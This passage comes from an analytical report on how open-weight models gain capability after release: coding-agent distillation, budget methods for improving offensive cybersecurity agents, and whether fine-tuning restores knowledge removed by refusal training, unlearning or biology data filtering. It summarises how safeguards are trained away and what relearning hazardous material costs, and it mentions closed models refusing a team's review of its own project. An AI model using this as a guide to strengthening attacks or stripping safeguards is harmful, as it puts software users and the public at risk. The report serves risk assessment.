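Others soon found cheaper methods. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) took code changes from projects' histories and used a language model to write the missing bug reports. Models trained on 400 examples with these artificial reports scored 27.8%, compared with 28.0% for models trained on 400 examples with real reports. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) planted bugs in working software to produce about 50,000 tasks for $1,360 and some 20 hours of human labour. Zeng and colleagues automated the installation of real projects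 and produced 10,169 tasks from 2,531 projects.

All four groups then used distillation to train Qwen models, keeping only the runs in which the teacher model's fix passed the tests. The Qwen models learned from whole runs, including which files the teacher opened and how it responded when a test failed.

### Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 2024 to 2026

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in November 2024. The table shows its scores on SWE-bench Verified across six projects that retrained it. "Runs" are recorded attempts by the teacher models.

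| Date | Project | Scaffold | Training | One attempt | Several attempts, with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None (model as released) | OpenHands | None | 7.0% | Not reported |
| December 2024 | SWE-Gym, Pan and colleagues | OpenHands | 491 runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6% | 32.0% (16 attempts) |
| April 2025 | R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues | R2E-Gym, based on OpenHands | 3,321 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 51.0% (26 attempts) |
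| April 2025 | SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues | SWE-agent | 5,016 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.2% | Not reported |
| June 2025 | Skywork-SWE, Zeng and colleagues | OpenHands | 8,209 runs by several closed models | 38.0% | 47.0% (8 attempts) |
| February 2026 | SWE-Master, Song and colleagues | R2E-Gym | About 12,600 runs by MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, then reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 70.8% (8 attempts) |
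| April 2026 | SWE-HERO, Ludwig and colleagues | OpenHands | About 313,000 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B | 62.2% | 64.6% (32 attempts) |

In 17 months, the same starting weights went from solving 35 of the 500 tasks to solving 311 with a single attempt. The smaller versions improved by an even larger factor. Pan and colleagues found that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 1.8% of the tasks, and Ludwig and colleagues trained it to solve 52.7%. It now solves more tasks in one attempt than the 32-billion-parameter model did a year earlier with 26 attempts and a verifier.

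Newer small models have since passed this one. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-27B at 72.4% as released and reports that heavily training the model on a different programming language lowered that score. Newer models can also improve a lot after release. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct from 22.0% to 64.0%.

### How much came from training

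Four of the single-attempt scores in the table come from models run in the OpenHands scaffold: 7.0%, 20.6%, 38.0% and 62.2%. The groups used different versions and settings, but OpenHands provides roughly the same tools each time, so most of the 55-point rise must come from training.

More training examples explain only part of that. A version that Yang and colleagues trained on 500 runs scored 28.2%, compared with 20.6% for Pan and colleagues' model after 491. A version that Ludwig and colleagues trained only on their 13,200 runs in which the teacher could execute code scored 55.7%, compared with the 38.0% that Zeng and colleagues got from 8,209 runs in the same scaffold. The teacher, the choice of tasks and the amount of text the model could handle all differed between projects, so these comparisons cannot show which mattered most.

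Ludwig and colleagues generated the rest of their data by having the teacher repair 150,000 tasks by reading the code, without running anything. They did this because installing old software so that it runs is slow and often fails. Adding two of these repair attempts per task to the training data raised the student's score from 55.7% to 62.2%. Its score on a benchmark covering other programming languages rose from 30.8% to 44.1%, although all the training tasks were in Python.

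Reinforcement learning added less, raising the score of Song and colleagues' model from 57.8% after distillation to 61.4%, and that of their 4-billion-parameter model from 27.6% to 33.4%.

The 2024 and 2025 projects used closed models as teachers, while the 2026 projects used open-weight models. The closed models' developers could in principle have detected this use and cut off access, but nobody can withdraw open weights once they are released. None of the open-weight teachers existed when Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder.

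### How much came from the scaffold and from repeated attempts

Someone testing Qwen2.5-Coder in November 2024 could have found some of the improvement by switching scaffolds. Pan and colleagues ran the 32-billion-parameter model on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite before fine-tuning it. It solved 3.0% of them in OpenHands and 19.0% in Moatless Tools, which takes the model through fixed stages. After the first round of fine-tuning, it solved 15.3% in OpenHands, so switching scaffolds raised the score more than that training did.

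The two gains probably overlap, because training on a teacher's runs also makes a model less likely to repeat itself or wander off task. When Pan and colleagues trained the model inside Moatless Tools, its score rose only from 19.0% to 19.7%. However, they used the model's own successful runs instead of a teacher's, so the result isn't directly comparable.

Repeated attempts added between 4.5 and 17 points. The gain depends heavily on the verifier. Jain and colleagues tried one verifier that runs newly written tests and another that only reads the agent's work. Each levelled off at 42–43%, but the two together reached 51.0%. In 64.4% of tasks, at least one of the 26 attempts was correct.

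With the best verifier available to them, Ludwig and colleagues raised their model's average from 60.1% to 64.6%. At least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 79.8% of tasks, so better verifiers could add up to 15 more points without any change to the model.

Song and colleagues came much closer to the limit, scoring 70.8% when always choosing the best of eight attempts would have scored 76.2%. Their verifier is a model that predicts test results, and they list test cases among its inputs. If these are the benchmark's hidden tests, the 70.8% overstates what a user could get, because someone with a new bug has no such tests.

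### Reinforcement learning on Qwen3-32B

A model can also improve at this work without a teacher. *DeepSWE* (2025), from Together AI and the Agentica research team, applied only reinforcement learning to Qwen3-32B. The model trained on about 4,500 of Jain and colleagues' tasks and received a reward when its fix passed the tests. After 200 training steps, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%. With 16 attempts and both kinds of verifier, it reached 59%.

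The trained agent had learned behaviors that nobody had demonstrated to it. It looked for unusual inputs that might break its fix and searched the project for existing tests to run. It also wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning when locating a fault and only 100 or 200 for routine steps.

This took 64 high-end GPUs six days, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. Zeng and colleagues' fine-tuning took 96 GPU-hours on a slightly different chip, not counting the compute used to run the teacher models. Distillation has since produced better results on this base model as well. Song and colleagues list SWE-Lego, a version of Qwen3-32B that reached 52.6% in one attempt after fine-tuning on worked examples alone.

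The DeepSWE team tried reinforcement learning on models already fine-tuned on Claude's runs, but saw no improvement after 100 iterations. Song and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to improve a distilled model. Their training collapsed when they followed DeepSWE's practice of ignoring unfinished runs, so they instead gave partial credit for fixes that were correct but not submitted.

The DeepSWE team also made little progress with practice tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, often because the model failed every attempt at a task and so had nothing to learn from. Zhang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for SWE-Gym, which is that some of its tests reject correct fixes. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for errors in the tests, and counted a suspected error only if the tests actually rejected a reasonable alternative fix. In their training sample, 74% of the tasks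 that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

Zhang and colleagues then trained that model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited ones of matching difficulty. Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three training runs. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain. The improvement is small, but it came from using newer AI models to clean up a two-year-old collection of tasks. Old training material can therefore become more useful as AI improves.

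### One model in different scaffolds

The next table compares scores for the same model in two scaffolds. The last column estimates, from the two scores, the share of tasks failed in the weaker scaffold that the better one solves.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gain, in points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Lite | 3.0% (OpenHands) | 19.0% (Moatless Tools) | 16.0 | 16% |
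| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.8 | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | SWE-bench Verified | 39.0% (Moatless Tools) | 53.0% (OpenHands) | 14.0 | 23% |
| GLM-4.7 | SWE-bench Verified | 66.2% (R2E-Gym) | 73.8% (developer's own) | 7.6 | 22% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 68.4% (R2E-Gym) | 74.0% (developer's own) | 5.6 | 18% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.3% (mini-SWE-agent) | 74.1% (OpenHands) | 5.8 | 18% |
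| Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-bench Multilingual | 62.8% (SWE-agent) | 64.3% (OpenHands) | 1.5 | 4% |

The first row comes from Pan et al., the GPT-4o scores from Yang et al., the Claude scores from Zeng et al., the GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 scores from Song et al., and the last two rows from Ludwig et al. Only the Qwen2.5-Coder comparison comes from a single group's own runs. In the other rows, step limits and other settings may differ along with the scaffold.

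The same scaffold can help one model and hold back another. Moatless Tools performed far better than OpenHands with Qwen2.5-Coder but far worse with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two comparisons used different benchmarks, but a likely reason is that Moatless Tools' fixed stages keep a weaker model on track and prevent a stronger one from going back to look at something else. Testing two models in a single scaffold can therefore rank them in the wrong order, as well as underestimate both.

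### Whether better models make scaffolds matter less

The choice of scaffold changed scores by fewer points for the open models of 2025 and 2026 than for the models of 2024. Consistent with this, METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and Claude Code or Codex.

Stronger models can also manage without tools that weaker ones seem to need. Ludwig and colleagues ran several models in OpenHands but did not let them run any of the project's code. MiniMax-M2.5 still solved 69.5% of SWE-bench Verified, down from 80.2%. Qwen2.5-Coder had solved only 7.0% with every tool available. Some of the 69.5% may come from memory of well-known Python projects, because the same restriction lowered the model's score more on the benchmark of other languages, from 74.1% to 57.2%.

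However, in every row except the last, the better scaffold removed 16% to 23% of failures, for both weak and strong models. Strong models simply have fewer failures to remove. If some of the remaining tasks have tests that reject correct fixes, no scaffold can repair those failures, and the better scaffold removed a larger share of the fixable ones than the table shows. Seven pairs of scores are too few to settle the question, especially as the developers' own scaffolds may suit their models unusually well.

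Losing just one tool can lower a current model's score substantially. Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 71.3% to 56.9% on SWE-bench Verified when it could not run code. But adding a tool to a scaffold that already works may help little. When Song and colleagues gave MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7 the navigation tools from the xarray example, the models' scores rose by 2.0 and 1.4 points. These gains are only ten and seven tasks out of 500 and could easily be luck. The models also needed slightly fewer steps.

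After further training with the navigation tools, Song and colleagues' own model scored 61.0%, practically the same as before, but it read 24% fewer tokens per task, which made it cheaper to run. They caution that the extra training may account for part of the reduction.

### Cursor's training on an open base

Companies can fit a model to a scaffold by training the model inside it. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, did this with its Composer models. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued training on text to improve the model's knowledge of code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor ran the reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the environment where customers would use the model.

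Rush adds that lowering the pretraining loss in the first phase led to better performance after the second. This gives some support to Pachocki's view that pretraining loss affects what later training can achieve. It also shows that outsiders can improve a released model's pretraining as well as its final fine-tuning.

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer noticed an internal identifier that referred to the base model, and a co-founder of Cursor then acknowledged the omission. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) and said the company was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

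Particle.news also reports a Cursor vice president's estimate that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computation used to train Composer 2. By that estimate, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as the base. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, uses the same base, and handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share of the computation at 85%, or nearly six times the base's share. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

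In Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. A developer who assumed that outsiders would use no more than a few per cent would have badly underestimated how much Cursor would use. Few organisations can afford training on this scale, but those that can may start from another developer's finished model and put their whole budget into the abilities they want.

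## Raising open models' performance on cybersecurity tasks

The methods that make open models better at repairing software also make them better at attacking it, because agents do both in the same kind of loop and a program can usually check the result.

### What the tests measure

The most common test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, or CTF. Competition organisers build a small program, website or encrypted file with a deliberate weakness and hide a string of text, the flag, behind it. An agent solves the puzzle by submitting the flag. Three collections recur in this research. InterCode CTF has 100 puzzles for high-school students, NYU CTF has 200 from a university competition, and Cybench has 40 from professional competitions. A real attacker's job is harder because a puzzle solver knows that a flaw exists and that somebody has already found a way to exploit it.

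Other tests use flaws in real software. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes one called CyberGym, in which the agent receives a program's source code and a description of a known bug, and must write an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. This is closer to real work, but the agent doesn't have to discover the bug, and an attacker would still have to turn the crash into control of a machine. CyberGym has four levels, which differ only in how much the agent is told. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the same model scores about five times higher at the most informative level than at the least informative one.

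A cyber range is a simulated network used to test whether an agent can carry out a whole series of steps. GLM-5.2 stalled on the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts inside a network of about 20 computers that has known weaknesses and no defenders.

### Five ways to improve an agent for $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an adversary could improve an open model's agent on a small budget, without help from an expert or a stronger model. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in an existing CTF scaffold that allowed 20 rounds of interaction per attempt. They set aside 10 unusable InterCode puzzles and divided the rest into 54 for practice and 36 for testing. The adversary had five options:

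- repeat the whole attempt until one succeeds;
- allow more rounds within an attempt;
- have the model read its last failed attempt and write advice for the next one (iterative prompt refinement);
- fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts at the practice puzzles (self-training);
- have the model rewrite the scaffold's workflow and keep the version that does best on the practice puzzles.

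Wei and colleagues report an improvement of over 40% relative to the original agent, using 8 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The original agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in one attempt, so a 40% improvement takes it to about 81%, a rise of 23 percentage points.

The next table converts the paper's average counts of failed puzzles into success rates. The starting figures differ slightly because they come from different sets of runs.

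| Option | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts instead of one | 58.1% | 80.6% | +22.5 |
| Ten attempts, with advice drawn from earlier failures | 55.0% | 81.4% | +26.4 |
| 30 rounds instead of 20 | 55.0% | 58.1% | +3.1 |
| Self-training, five passes through the data | 55.0% | 53.3% | −1.7 |
| Workflow after two rewrites | 55.0% | 63.3% | +8.3 |

Only the two options that involve retries come near the headline figure. The budget would have allowed up to 33 attempts without advice, or 15 with it. Wei and colleagues consider advice the riskiest option because it leads to solutions in fewer attempts, but ten attempts with advice solved only about a third of a puzzle more, on average, than ten without it.

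An attacker can retry only if the target can be reset, which Wei and colleagues call a non-stateful setting. In a stateful setting, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures, the attacker may get only one chance. Better preparation can still help, but the largest single-attempt gain in the table is 8 points, a relative improvement of about 15%.

The evidence on self-training is inconsistent. Wei and colleagues report in their main text that a model fine-tuned on just 33 of its own successful runs beat the original at every number of attempts, but their failure counts show it doing slightly worse. The difference is less than one puzzle out of 36, so the experiment doesn't establish much about whether self-training helps or hurts.

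Allowing more rounds helped little on the harder collections. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 left the agent solving about 2.5 of Cybench's 40 puzzles per run and increased its result on NYU CTF's 200 from 6.5 to 6.8. In one run with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent began repeating itself at round 5 and never stopped. More attempts did improve scores on these collections, though with diminishing returns.

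Still, $36 is very little compared with what a determined group could spend, and the experiment excluded obvious improvements such as web access, reinforcement learning and human advice. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, lead author Wei describes the space of such modifications as a bubble around the tested model and says evaluators should measure its size at a given compute budget.

### Training on security puzzles

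Wei and colleagues deliberately kept outside knowledge from the model, but other researchers have added it. Practice material used to be scarce because organisers often shut down a puzzle's servers after a competition, but competitors publish detailed write-ups of their solutions. For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,188 of these write-ups and used two copies of DeepSeek-V3 to simulate solving each puzzle. One copy played the competitor, while the other had the write-up, imitated the computer's responses and occasionally gave a hint. The researchers kept the runs that reached the correct flag and fine-tuned Qwen models on 9,464 of them.

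In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same researchers rebuilt 658 old puzzles as working software that a model could practise on. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 486 successful runs. The table shows single-attempt scores for Qwen3-32B, excluding 17 test puzzles that no longer work.

| Collection | Puzzles | As released | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
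|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All | 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

Cyber-Zero's training raised the number of solved puzzles from 71 to 108. On the 40 professional puzzles, the number solved rose from 2 to 7. CTF-Dojo achieved nearly the same overall gain with about a twentieth of the examples, which suggests that a run on working software is much more useful for training than a simulated one.

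The Cyber-Zero model also did slightly better than its teacher, DeepSeek-V3, which solved 30.3% of the same puzzles, probably because the write-ups added human competitors' knowledge to the training data. A developer who treated the teacher's score as the upper limit for distillation would have underestimated how well the trained model could do.

Larger and newer models have gained from security training too. *CyberFactory* (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters and raised its score on CyberGym from 29.6% to 58.1%, with one hour per task. The trained model beat the newer and larger GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, by 14.8 points. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) used reinforcement learning on a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and raised the number of high-school puzzles it solved from 5 to 17, slightly more than GPT-5 solved in the same scaffold.

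### GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and the harness

In 2026 the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo compared open models with Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs, first with Claude Code and then with a different harness. Iozzo reported in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that the open models trailed Opus on the harder programs, but a good harness closed most of the gap. Iozzo also concluded that post-training mattered more than architecture. The best evidence for this is a pair of Z.ai models, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, that share a base model. GLM-5.1 matched Opus across the board.

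On CyberGym's public leaderboard, GLM-5 scored 43.2% and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7%, noze reports. Z.ai submitted both results and ran both models in Claude Code. Because both runs used the same base and harness, later training by Z.ai is the most likely cause of the 25-point gain, although nobody outside the company appears to have controlled the runs. As with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, testing the first model showed much less capability than the base could support.

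These numbers are comparable only within one set-up. *CyberFactory* measured GLM-5.2, a successor to GLM-5.1, at 43.3% on the same benchmark. Z.ai's newer model is unlikely to be so much worse. The one-hour limit, the harness or the information given to the agent could each explain the difference.

Harnesses built for security work can add to what a general coding tool provides. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) divides an attack on a web application into stages and assigns them to several agents, each running in OpenCode, an ordinary coding scaffold. With GLM-5.2, this system did better than OpenCode alone, so the improvement came from the division of labour. It solved 97.5% of 40 tasks that required finding an undisclosed flaw. The closed GPT-5.6 scored 93.1%, but on only 34 of the tasks, so the results do not show that the open system is better. The gain over OpenCode alone was smaller on harder,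 more realistic tasks, which the researchers attribute to those tasks depending more on the model's own reasoning.

APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) goes further and attributes the ability to find new flaws to the harness. Its author built a harness called IronCurtain and used it to find previously unknown flaws with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and the open GLM-5.1. All three models are strong, so the result shows that one harness can work with several good models, but not that the model hardly matters.

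In a *CyberFactory* experiment, researchers gave GLM-5.2 instructions for analysing vulnerabilities. Its use of the recommended exploration method rose from 3.8% to 99.9%, but its success rate rose only from 43.3% to 46.5%. The instructions probably helped more than these scores suggest, because the 46.5% came from runs of 15 minutes instead of 60. Even so, the agent failed at more than half the tasks while following the recommended method almost perfectly.

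Users can also combine several open models. Dualuse's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 on ten simulated penetration tests, in which an agent looks for a way into a system. Because the two models approached the tests differently, their combined results matched those of the closed model Opus 4.7. The pair had twice the token budget of either model alone, and ten tests are too few for a precise comparison.

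### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but made the model available only to selected organisations because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The flaws it found included a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing such flaws, soon tested whether small, cheap models could find them too.

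*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, reports the company's results. AISLE gave eight models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, along with some context about how the system uses it, and asked them to assess the code. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on how the computer handles very large numbers. The larger gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, but Qwen3-32B described the code as robust.

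Fort concludes that a company's advantage lies in the system around the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells such a system and uses models from several developers. But it published the full transcripts, so others can check what the models received.

The main objection is that AISLE left out the search for the flawed code. Mythos had to find the flawed functions in whole operating systems, but the small models were given the right function and sometimes a hint about what to look for. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum discussion, compares this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. A critic in the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* cites a test by the security company Semgrep, in which even frontier models missed these flaws without hints.

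Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what the models would do alone, and that AISLE did not test them with tools or make them build a working attack. Fort replies that a good scaffold would select suspicious functions anyway. A cheap model could also examine every function in a program.

Whether that works depends on how often the models raise false alarms. After a reader pointed out the problem, AISLE also gave the models the repaired FreeBSD function. Six models each examined it three times and reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions would produce about 100 false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of two thirds, it would produce over 6,000. The rate should be lower on ordinary code than on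 a recently repaired function, but it would have to be very low before anyone could rely on the results without further checks.

AISLE's test is therefore good evidence that small open models can recognise some serious flaws when they examine the right code, but weak evidence that they can replace Mythos. A harness can run a suspected exploit and discard it if it fails, which would remove many false alarms, but AISLE did not measure how much this would help.

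### Tests by the British and American institutes

Both governments' institutes tested GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technically minded novice to expert, and allowed five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it was level with Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. In the institute's 2025 tests, open models had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

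*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American institute CAISI, uses different tests and also estimates that the model's cyber ability is close to that of Opus 4.6. The first test, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives each flaw and its fix, and earns credit for each stage of turning the flaw into a powerful exploit. The second test, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult puzzles.

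| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

The gap was widest on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high. This fits AISLE's results, where the small models could often explain a flaw but none found Mythos's way of delivering a large attack in 15 small pieces.

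Refusals hardly affected either institute's measurements. GLM-5.2 declined most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it never refused on the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI used to check for refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the British institute's tasks but complied after a few more attempts.

Both institutes tested the models largely as their developers released them and trained none of them on security tasks, so the results are closer to as-released capability than to effective capability. The difference matters because retraining can change which open model is strongest. On CyberGym, the strongest was *CyberFactory*'s retrained version of an older Qwen model, rather than the model the institutes had identified as the best available.

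Contamination could distort tests of retrained models, because CAISI's CTF-Archive and CTF-Dojo's practice puzzles both come from a teaching platform at Arizona State University.

### Why the gains vary

Success rates vary widely by type of puzzle. On CTF-Dojo's collection, Qwen3-32B as released solved 21.9% of the cryptography puzzles but only 1.8% of those that required exploiting a compiled program. About a fifth of NYU CTF's puzzles require this kind of exploitation, compared with 2 of the 91 usable puzzles in InterCode CTF. Improvement on InterCode CTF's high-school puzzles is therefore a poor guide to improvement on harder ones.

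Hints can raise a model's score as much as training does. When Zhuo and colleagues added competitors' write-ups to the prompts for the 150 of their 658 puzzles that had them, Qwen3-32B's overall score rose from 17.2% to 24.3%. If its results on the other puzzles stayed the same, its score on those 150 rose by about 31 points. This helps explain why the same model can do well in AISLE's test and fail in one without hints.

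Some of the measured improvement has little to do with security. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the original agent failed about three puzzles per run because the scaffold could not parse its output. Rewriting the workflow eliminated these failures, and the agent solved three more puzzles.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder models that the SWE-smith project had trained to repair software. The 32-billion-parameter version solved only 12.7% of the security puzzles, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size, and the 7-billion-parameter version solved none. Zhuo and colleagues infer that software skills don't transfer to security. However, after Cyber-Zero's training the smaller model scored 16.7%, practically the same as an ordinary Qwen model after the same training. Software training had probably made it unable to work in an unfamiliar scaffold without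 destroying its underlying skills, so its initial score of zero greatly understated what the weights could do.

The quality of the starting model also matters. Training can make up for smaller size, as when Qwen3-8B scored 23.2% after Cyber-Zero's training, slightly above the untrained 32-billion-parameter model. But Wei and colleagues saw on Cybench that a weak model gains little from more rounds on puzzles far beyond its ability. Among stronger models, gpt-oss gained little on cyber tasks when OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible, whereas GLM-5.1 improved greatly on GLM-5. The gain from further training seems to depend on how much relevant training the developer has already done, which an outsider usually cannot see.

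### Use by defenders

Defenders can use the same training and harnesses on their own software. They have an advantage in stateful settings because they can copy their systems and test them repeatedly without setting off an alarm. Attackers can also copy and test widely used open-source programs this way.

Open models are sometimes the only ones that will help with cybersecurity tasks. *Open models open harnesses open security* describes how a team tried to review its own open-source project with Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but both models refused. After closed models failed to help the AI company Hugging Face respond to an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

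Defenders must verify and repair a flaw before finding it protects anyone, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. Verification and repair take much more work than the discovery scores suggest. In CyberGym's test on current software, noze reports, agents produced 759 crashes. People examined these and found 9 distinct, previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company planned to use that time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Such a delay also gives software maintainers a little longer to prepare, but outsiders can begin improving the model as soon as the weights are released.

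## Whether later training restores withheld biological knowledge

Anyone who downloads a model can train away the safeguards that its developer added late in training. Some developers therefore remove hazardous material from the data before training, so that outsiders have less hazardous knowledge to recover later. The best-documented tests of this approach, called pretraining data filtering, concern biology.

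### Refusal, suppression and ignorance

Suppose a developer wants a model to withhold information about the date library from the billing example. The simplest method is to train the finished model to refuse questions about it. The contents of the library's manual remain in the weights, so an outsider can undo the refusal training with examples that contain no facts about the library.

The developer could instead use unlearning, training the finished model to do badly on the subject. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, trains the model so that its internal activity is scrambled whenever it processes text about the unwanted topic. However, most of the knowledge seems to survive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. In previous studies, several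 hundred or fewer steps of further training consistently undid such safeguards.

If a developer leaves a biology manual out of the training data, the model never learns its contents. An outsider then needs a copy of the manual and enough computation to train the model on it. Undoing a refusal or an unlearning method elicits knowledge the model already has, whereas teaching it what a filter removed is closer to creating new knowledge and depends on what data the outsider has.

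### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in how the researchers had filtered the text. A program checked every document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, and about 92% passed. The strong filter discarded the rest. In a weaker version, a small AI classifier checked the documents flagged in the final stage of training and put back those it classified as harmless.

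Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model. It also removed a lot of harmless biology text. On a realistic test set, the list of terms flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

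| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the first version and nearly all of it on the second, with little effect on general ability. But even the unfiltered model scored only 18 points above guessing. The researchers did not try to make their models competitive, and a stronger model might infer more from the documents that remain.

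The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 24,453 scientific papers about it. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with post-training safeguards could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those post-training safeguards, but did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subjects. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own bug reports might therefore accidentally restore knowledge the model had been trained to unlearn.

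O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still a small amount of training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same experiment as showing that a run of this length recovers the lost performance. They estimate that one run takes about 10 GPU-hours and costs $50. The original training took about 15,600 GPU-hours, so reversing the filter would take less than 0.1% of that compute.

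That price is for an outsider who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. They don't know how good the data would have to be. If a rough collection of papers works nearly as well as one selected by experts, the obstacle is much smaller than the $200,000 figure implies.

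The researchers also tried supplementing the filter by adding deliberately false biology to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the test. They suspect that the text helped the models guess because it was about biology, even though it was false.

### Information from a prompt or a search tool

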